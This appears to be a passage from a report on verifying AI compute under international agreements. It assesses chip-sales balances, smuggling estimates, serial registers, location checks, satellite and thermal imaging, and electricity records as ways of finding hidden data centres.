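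The assumed errors may be too small. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Errors for different chips and quarters partly cancel, so the total is probably more accurate, but a 10% error is still optimistic.

Epoch AI's production and ownership figures for Nvidia and AMD are also linked, because it estimates total sales and then works out each owner's share. If it overestimates sales by 10%, it will overestimate most owners' holdings by about 10% too, and the remainder by only 0.45 million. With a 5% error in the traced share as well, the uncertainty is about 0.9 million instead of 2.2 million. This uncertainty is still nine times the size of the hidden cluster. However, a mistake in the sales estimate affects both sides of the subtraction, so it does not show up as a discrepancy.

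### What is in the remainder

Most of the remainder probably belongs to ordinary companies that Epoch AI has not counted individually. Epoch AI lists specialised cloud companies, national computing projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and government research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest specialised cloud company, has 850 MW of active data-centre capacity. At 1.3 kW per chip plus a third for cooling, that would power about 490,000 H100s, or more H100-equivalents if the chips are newer. This one well-known company may therefore account for a seventh or more of the 3.36 million.

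Timing explains some of the rest. Epoch AI usually counts a chip as sold when the designer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The server must then reach its owner, and installing it can take weeks or months. If the world's stock was growing 2.5-fold a year, designers delivered about 1.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the final month of 2025. Many of those would still have been in transit or in boxes, so a search of data centres would not have found them running.

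The other adjustments are smaller or harder to estimate. Epoch AI leaves out chips that the designers have not yet sold, so the auditor should not subtract them again. It still counts retired chips, and it covers only five designers. The ownership data also attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a developer such as OpenAI can use many chips while owning very few.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is a reasonable guess, but the errors above are as large as the limit. The limit is also of little use for judging smaller holdings, because a million H100-equivalents could make up ten clusters of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000.

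A balance works better for one country and one kind of chip. If a country has imported 50,000 H100s and inspectors count 48,500 in its data centres and 500 in scrap, 1,000 are unaccounted for. With a 1% error in both the import figure and the count, that difference is uncertain by about 700, so the auditor has a reason to look further but can't be sure that any chips are missing. Comparing the serial numbers of the imported chips with those of the counted chips would show which ones, if any, are missing.

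### Trade records, company registers and procurement notices

When serial numbers are unavailable, investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of a chip's route from public documents. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, does this using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership information. It identifies three pathways by which Nvidia chips under US export restrictions probably reached China.

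| Pathway | What C4ADS found | What the records can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | That a named buyer procured a restricted chip | Where the seller got it |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, 2023 to 2025 | That someone declared restricted chips bound for Hong Kong or China | Who used them in the end |
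| Companies with unclear owners | Possible Chinese ties among the owners of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Who owns shares in whom | Whether any chip went to China |

The procurement records are the strongest evidence, because a Chinese university that buys a restricted chip has little reason to invent the purchase. But a contract does not prove delivery, so an auditor would still want a delivery note or a photograph of the installed server. The price of about $30,000 per chip is plausible for advanced Nvidia hardware.

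The shipments averaged $268,000, roughly the cost of one server with eight chips at that price. Customs records can therefore reveal very small shipments, but only if the exporter named the chip in the declaration rather than describing it as something else. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and Kondi concludes that the findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips.

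The ownership evidence is much weaker. Many lawful companies have Chinese shareholders, and a link between a shareholder and a government does not show where a server is. Such a link can justify asking the company for its equipment list, but Kondi describes only possible ties.

An auditor could repeat the method by searching procurement notices for the names of restricted chips and looking up the sellers in company registers. A seller founded last month, with no website and no previous contracts, deserves more attention than an established computer dealer. The auditor could then search customs data from neighbouring countries for the seller and its affiliates, matching them by address and company number.

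Trade data can also show a discrepancy without identifying individual shipments. When one country exports goods to another, both usually record the trade, so the two figures should be similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A Chinese importer has less reason than the exporter to hide the trade, because reselling chips subject to US export controls is legal in China.

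Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling, which is appropriately cautious. Countries often disagree about trade figures because they value or classify goods differently, or because they differ in how they treat goods that pass through a third country. Many servers also contain no AI chips. If all the missing value were AI servers at about $31,000 per chip, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips. An ordinary 10% disagreement on $3.8 billion would hide about 12,000 chips, so the comparison cannot detect a flow much smaller than that.

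Customs records also give a rough idea of where chips end up. In October 2026, Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. According to its ownership data, Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two figures for China cover different periods, and the first counts chips by location while the second counts them by owner, so the difference should not be attributed to smuggling.

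### Buyers without room for their chips

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged several people who had worked for the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises the allegation that they sold $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed many of them on to China. Prosecutors allege that the buyer, which the indictment calls only Company-1, could neither store nor use as many servers as it was buying.

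An auditor could make the same check by using an invoice to estimate how much power a company's chips need. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have paid for about 80,000 chips. At 1.3 kW each, they would need 104 MW before cooling, and probably more, since about half were B200s, which are newer than H100s and use more power. A company running that many chips should have leases, building permits and an electricity connection to match. If its sites can supply only a few megawatts, most of the chips must be somewhere else.

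The explanation may be innocent. A growing cloud company may order servers a year before its building is ready, or buy them for a customer that has its own data centre. The auditor should ask for warehouse receipts and the customers' names, and confirm them directly with the warehouse and the customers. The check also gets weaker as purchases get smaller, because a company could rent room for three hundred chips in an ordinary data centre at short notice, and an outsider may never see the lease.

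The charges are allegations until a court decides. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers, or about 16,000 chips at the same price, reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the other servers did too. Epoch AI therefore puts the amount diverted in this case at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It noted in April 2026 that courts had not yet ruled on most of the smuggling allegations it had collected. An exception is the Hao Global case, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

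According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in the C4ADS report, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's data centres found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have a capacity of about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

This comparison is unusually direct, but it is reliable only if Nvidia saw every site and the two figures cover the same date. Some of the hardware may have been in storage or on its way to a data centre. Epoch AI gives journalists' findings less weight than an indictment and includes in its calculation the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

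Auditors should also treat the seller's inspections with caution. Nvidia has the serial numbers and the right to visit many customers, but it earns money from every sale, and a missing server reflects badly on its controls. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's checks on customers. An auditor should ask for the original site counts, with dates and serial numbers, rather than accept a statement that everything was in order.

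### Estimates of how many chips went to China

Several researchers have tried to estimate how many chips smugglers have taken to China in total, including those that nobody has reported. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published an estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI then made its own. These are the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, as Epoch AI compares them:

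| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips by the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's when measured in chips and 47% higher in H100-equivalents. Roughly half of the disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

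The rest comes mainly from the evidence they use. CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming between 38 and 150 sellers that year, and that a typical seller sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, as Epoch AI assumes, the total is about 146,000.

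The range for sales per seller is wide because most sellers do not publish their sales. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It warned that this data was probably unreliable. If several sellers advertise the same shipment, for example, the total counts it more than once.

Epoch AI made a second calculation from known cases of diversion. Its list of allegations adds up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. It reduced this for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and then increased it for smuggling that nobody has detected. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate:

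| Share of smuggling that investigators detect | Total, if 130,000 known H100-equivalents really reached China |
|---|---|
| 80% | 160,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Epoch AI's central assumption is a detection rate of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. This rate affects the total more than any other number. Nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

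The known cases gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the seller count gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging simulated results from each. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range, and the combined lower limit of 290,000 is above the lower limits of both calculations (180,000 and 230,000). A total of 200,000 probably shouldn't be ruled out.

The three published estimates also don't independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its seller calculation from CNAS. If reporters overestimated the number of sellers, all three estimates are too high.

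The 56 university chips and 50 shipments in the C4ADS report amount to perhaps 500 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. But 660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and well within the chip balance's uncertainty of 2.2 million, so the balance would have looked normal throughout. Investigators learned of the large cases because somebody examined a particular buyer.

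None of the three estimates counts chips that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad. Such rental is generally legal under US export controls, and the record lists the cloud company as the owner.

### Serial-number registers

The factory would enter each chip's serial number in a chip register, and the seller and buyer would record every later transfer. The auditor could then see the last known holder of a missing chip, which a balance cannot show. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a register of chip locations. These registers would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre.

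An inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of all of them, but finding all 300 chips in a sample only rules out, with 95% confidence, losses of more than about 1%. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, enough to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about three days. At a large site, it may be worth having the servers report all their serial numbers electronically and visiting a sample to check the reports. The inspector should also look up some chips from the floor in the register, in case someone has reported them as scrapped.

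The main gap is chips that owners bought before the register began. If the world's stock continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, these would make up 40% of total computing power after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three, but their number would fall only as chips broke. A register that started at the end of 2025 would have left out 20 million H100-equivalents, and a cluster of 100,000 among them would be no easier to find after three years of growth. Governments would need owners to declare their existing chips and would have to check those declarations by other means.

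### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to show that a chip is still in the country where its owner said it would be. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be at most 150 km from the landmark for each millisecond the reply takes.

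If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 km and cannot be in China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Hong Kong and much of southern China. The chip may still be in Singapore on a slow connection, so a late reply is a reason to test again from other landmarks, not evidence of smuggling. The reply must also carry a digital signature that only that chip can make, because otherwise another machine could have sent it.

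The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to make a way of verifying location a condition of exporting any covered chip. An amendment text from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would give the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement. The committee's earlier *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular site audits, or certificates from a US-based company that kept continuous control of the chips.

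The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, but The Lobby News' bill record, *Chip Security Act*, lists a 42 to 0 vote. That record shows no vote by the full House or Senate. In July, senators planned to include the measure in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, though it was uncertain whether the defence bill would pass.

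Nvidia has said that it wants no "backdoors", "kill switches" or "spyware" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, argues in response that the text rules out requiring any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation. A location check like the one described above does not need to switch anything off, but the chip must answer messages from outside. Some owners of secure or military data centres will not allow this and would probably need site audits instead.

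The hardest result to interpret is no response from a chip. Suppose an exporter has 200,000 chips abroad and 2% fail to respond in a given week because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. Those 4,000 chips, if they were H100s in one place, could train a model to 10²⁵ FLOP in about 72 days. Most faults get fixed, so the exporter can ignore chips that respond the following week and ask customers about those that don't respond for a month. If a customer cannot produce the missing chips, the exporter knows their serial numbers and last confirmed location, but someone still has to find them.

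## Satellite and thermal images of data centres

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building with tens of thousands of them usually has rows of fans or cooling towers outside. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the owner's permission, even if the chips are missing from every record. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the sharpest commercial satellites can make out an object the size of a cutting board and return to a priority site 15 times a day. An auditor can therefore get good pictures of almost any known site, but finding an unknown one is much harder.

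### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI runs the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a public database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how the researchers find each site and estimate its capacity.

The search usually begins with an announcement, a news story or somebody else's database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They find other sites by luck. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

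From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers look for a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, which are plain rectangular units in a row beside the building
- a substation, where the site connects to the electricity grid

They then identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit with many small fans, while a cooling tower has a few much larger ones and releases heat from water into the air. Counting the fans takes very sharp images, with pixels no more than 30 cm across. Epoch AI has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses them to estimate each unit's capacity from its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It converts the result into IT power, the electrical demand of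 the computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove.

At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' maximum water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. If the overhead is 10%, the computing equipment can use about 190 MW, enough for 147,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each.

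The number of chips is less certain than the power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI works out which chips a building probably contains from its owner, its opening date and the chips the owner had bought by the previous quarter. It estimates that the whole Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. An auditor who does not know a building's owner cannot narrow down the chips this way. At those two ratios, 10 MW of IT power could correspond to anywhere from about 8,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents.

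Older images show when construction took place. The European satellite Sentinel-2 photographs the same places every few days, and its images are free. Its pixels are 10 m across, which is too coarse to count fans but fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 measurements of plant cover to date the start of construction at 19 large American sites.

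The date a building began operating is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* treats one building as operational because the fans on its cooling towers have coloured smears in the image. Satellites often record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. The opening date matters because a site that opened in July could have done only half as much training that year as one that opened in January.

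### Errors and coverage

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI's actual errors have been smaller. In two cases it obtained the true capacity, and its estimates were almost exactly right. Elsewhere, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as a figure based on the number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so errors at new sites will probably be larger. Its further analysis suggests that the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate 80% of the time, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between about 71 and 140 MW.

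Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips, so an auditor who ruled out every building without visible cooling would miss them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

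Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They run from 139 to 190 MW, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

The hub covered 13 American sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated their capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide, and gave the share as about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten later applied that 15% to a larger world total of 20.2 million, which would put about 3 million H100-equivalents in the hub's data centres, half a million more than Epoch AI counted. The original 2.5 million is about 12% of the larger total.

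Epoch AI reported that by late 2026 the hub covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. On 3 December it estimated that these sites had 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. It also warns that many sites below 100 MW may be too obscure for it to find. The coverage figure therefore doesn't show how often a determined search would miss a data centre.

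### What images contradicted at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public statements about them. One is a 100 MW data centre that the Emirati company Khazna has been building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates.

| Date | Khazna's statement | What images show |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Construction has begun; the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed ground and the outline of the site, the day before the announcement |
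| April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete; the first phase will be finished in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations, 18 days before the statement |
| May and June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, going down over the foundations |
| August 2025 | | Steel nearly complete, with foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

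The images support the first part of the October statement but contradict the claim about steel. The April image predates the claim by 18 days, so it would leave some doubt on its own, but the May and June images show that the foundations were still unfinished weeks after the claim. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The images also show that the original opening date was unrealistic, and Khazna's April statement had already given a later one.

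Khazna exaggerated its progress at a site it had announced in Ajman. A company that wanted to avoid reporting a data centre would have reason to hide its progress and would not publicise the location. The Ajman case is good evidence that images can test a construction timetable, but it provides little evidence about the chance of finding an unannounced site.

The second site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local electricity company had published an image with two substations labelled, one of 8 MW and the other of 150 MW. In a newer image, the Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about the same size as the larger one and inferred that it could supply another 150 MW. This matched the electricity company's announcement that xAI would receive another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW.

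Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which includes the published figure. If each chip accounts for 1.3 kW plus a third more for cooling, that is 115,000 to 290,000 H100s. The site's stated capacity of 200,000 GPUs falls within this range, so the estimate is correct but not very precise. It is also not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because the Federation's author had worked on the hub.

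The clearest contradiction at Colossus was that xAI had installed more gas turbines than its permits allowed. Images taken from a chartered aircraft revealed this. The Federation thinks a satellite could also have shown the turbines, but campaigners already knew which site to photograph.

The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The images are also expensive, selling for between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending on their sharpness and the supplier. One set covering a country of 30,000 km², about the size of Belgium, would cost $450,000 at the lowest price and $9 million at $300 per square kilometre. It would be cheaper to search free images for new construction and buy sharp ones only for likely sites.

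### What thermal images add

An ordinary photograph may show a building's cooling equipment but not whether it is running. Thermal cameras can help show this because they measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature varies little during the day, because a data centre's chips and cooling run constantly. An office's temperature usually varies more as people come and go.

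In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing its cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). The company sells such images. A data centre training an AI model could give off as much heat, so an auditor would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

A thermal camera's resolution limits how small a site it can detect. The American satellite Landsat-8 has thermal pixels 100 m across, each covering 10,000 m², so a 2,000 m² building fills only a fifth of one. If the building's roof is 10°C warmer than its surroundings, the pixel appears about 2°C warmer, and a car park in the sun could easily have the same effect. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 m. The same roof would cover about 160 of its pixels, but a shipping container would cover only two or three.

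SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises monitoring that works "regardless of weather". This claim is somewhat doubtful, because thick cloud blocks infrared radiation from the ground. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that cloud leaves persistent gaps in the coverage of conventional thermal satellites. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, so they can help track construction, but they do not measure heat.

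Heat is also harder to see once it has spread through a large volume of water. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface. The warming from a smaller source is approximately:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth)

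Teague and colleagues calculate that 200 MW of heat entering a current of 0.17 m/s, and mixing through a strip 100 m wide and 10 m deep, would warm the sea by about 0.3°C. This is no more than the natural variation in many places. A 10 MW source would warm the same water by about 0.015°C. A large site would be easier to detect in very calm water, where 150 MW would cause warming of between 0.7 and 2.4°C. They conclude that underwater data centres are an unlikely way to hide computing and would be most visible during construction and maintenance.

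### Cooling equipment at smaller sites

The equipment that identifies a large data centre becomes more ordinary as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare typical equipment at data centres of three sizes with what is common on American commercial buildings. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, while the table uses 1.3 kW per chip.

| IT power | H100s | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
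|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 7,700 | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large plant of water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers of some kind: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but 3% of the others |
| 1 MW | 770 | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 kW | 77 | Outdoor condensers, like those of ordinary air conditioning | Similar packaged units: 43% of all buildings |

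A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 m², and a group of large cooling towers looks out of place beside such a small building. These towers are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. A 1 MW site would normally use air-cooled chillers, which would look unremarkable on a medium-sized commercial building. A 100 kW data centre fits entirely in a 12 m container.

A site of about 1 MW can therefore reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in a year without any unusual equipment outside. Satellite images are even less useful for finding the smallest data centres that should be in the EU's energy register, which starts at 500 kW. They are better suited to the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because reaching it in less than a year requires a site larger than 10 MW.

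### Clymer's image classifier

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

The program missed all four of the small data centres it was tested on, but it may still be able to recognise some. A program that recognised 53% of small data centres would miss four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its detection rate is about 53%. An auditor who treated the program as useless below 10 MW could be giving up a method that finds up to half of small sites.

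The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret without the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give in their summary. If there were 20 large sites, a program with a true detection rate of 86% would recognise all of them about 5% of the time. With 100 sites, a program would need a true detection rate of about 97% to have the same chance.

None of the four missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, partly because cooling equipment changes around that size. They acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

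### False alarms in a search of every building

A classifier's usefulness also depends on its false-positive rate, the share of non-target buildings that it flags. Suppose a regulator uses one to search a million buildings, of which 100 are undeclared data centres. If the classifier detects all 100 and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in a hundred flagged buildings will be an undeclared data centre.

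Whether a regulator can manage 10,000 flagged buildings depends on how it checks them. If an analyst needs five minutes to examine each one in a sharper image, the work will take one person about 840 hours, or 21 weeks. Sending inspectors to all of them would not be feasible in most countries. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and the regulator could consider visiting every flagged building.

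A second test that also wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The two tests may well make mistakes about the same buildings. A large hospital can have chillers, backup generators and a substation, so checking for generators after finding chillers would rule out few hospitals. Asking the local authority what the building is would be more useful.

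Even a classifier that never mistook another building for a data centre would flag many lawful sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. The regulator would have to exclude the sites already in its register and ask the owners of the rest what equipment they have.

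These calculations also assume that owners leave their cooling equipment in view. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if owners actively conceal them. Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building one of the easiest places to hide a data centre, because deliveries and staff attract little attention there. If the building already exists, Sentinel-2 images will show no cleared land or new roof. Baker and colleagues expect images to be most useful when inspectors can also visit suspect sites.

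## Electricity, generators and permits as evidence

A data centre inside an old warehouse may look ordinary from above, but its chips need electricity. Somebody usually meters the supply, and the owner may need permits for generators. An auditor with these records can estimate how many chips the site could run, but will find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing, or whether the electricity goes to chips at all.

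### From a meter reading to a number of chips

Suppose a meter records 3,600 MWh in a 30-day month (720 hours). The site used 5 MW on average, some of which went to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. This overhead is measured by *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI gives an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and cites an industry average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. For peak demand, it assumes a default PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

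The auditor also needs to know the load, which is the equipment's average power as a share of its maximum. For the same amount of electricity, a lower load implies more chips, because chips that are often idle use less electricity each.

number of chips = metered power ÷ (PUE × maximum power per chip × load)

An H100 accounts for 1.3 kW, as before. For newer servers, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. A B200 that itself uses 1.2 kW therefore accounts for about 2.1 kW in total, and it has the capacity of roughly 2.5 H100s.

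| Assumptions for a 5 MW reading | H100s | B200s | Capacity of the B200s in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest chips: PUE 1.4, load 100% | 2,700 | 1,700 | 4,300 |
| Middle: PUE 1.3, load 80% | 3,700 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Most chips: PUE 1.2, load 60% | 5,300 | 3,300 | 8,300 |

The reading is therefore consistent with anything from 2,700 to 8,300 H100-equivalents, even if the auditor knows that the site contains only AI chips. An invoice naming the chip would narrow the range considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much power use depends on hardware, in which one specialised mining machine using 1,372 watts can do the same work as half a million PlayStation 3 consoles using 40 MW.

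Meter readings are more useful for setting an upper limit on how much training took place. If all the computing equipment's electricity went to busy H100s, they could perform between 2.8×10²⁴ and 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP in the month. Training a model to the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take at least 90 days, or at least 58 days with B200s. Idle chips and other equipment would lower the monthly total, but 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double it.

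Permits and grid documents describe what a site could use, which may be very different from what it uses. An air-quality permit for backup generators normally states their number and size. Epoch AI finds that their total capacity often matches the data centre's peak demand, but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. The total can also overstate demand if some generators are spares. For example, a permit for four 2 MW generators could be for a 6 MW site with one spare or a 4 MW site with two.

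Requests for grid connections are even weaker evidence. By December 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests from large users for about 226 GW, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is half the average electricity demand of the United States, so developers will clearly never build many of these projects.

### Who else uses electricity this way

A data centre's electricity demand is high and changes little between day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises when people arrive and falls when they leave. A utility can look for this difference by calculating each customer's *load factor*, which is average demand divided by peak demand. An office that averages 400 kW and peaks at 1 MW has a load factor of 40%, while a data centre that averages 900 kW with the same peak has a load factor of 90%.

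Many other customers have flat demand too. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones, and consider how well a data centre would blend in with them:

| Continuous demand | H100-equivalents | Customers with similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals and universities |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Cold stores, telephone exchanges, supermarkets, hotels and hospitals |
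| 100 kW | 100 | Medium-sized businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work, of which the United States has millions |

Suppose a utility has 1,000 customers that each have a peak demand of around 1 MW, and 20 of them are data centres. If 19 of the data centres and 10% of the other customers have a load factor above 85%, the test will select 19 data centres and 98 other customers. The utility could rule out most of the 98 by looking up what they do, since a cold store or hospital is easy to recognise from its name and address.

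Power demand that doesn't fit the building is more informative than flat demand alone. A dry-goods warehouse, for example, has no obvious use for 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with satellite images because a site that looks normal from above may still use an abnormal amount of power.

The smallest site that electricity demand can reveal depends on the other customers nearby. A new 1 MW demand would stand out in a village, but not in an industrial estate full of cold stores. So many customers draw around 100 kW that searching the whole grid for a site of that size would be hopeless without other evidence.

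### Telling training, inference and mining apart

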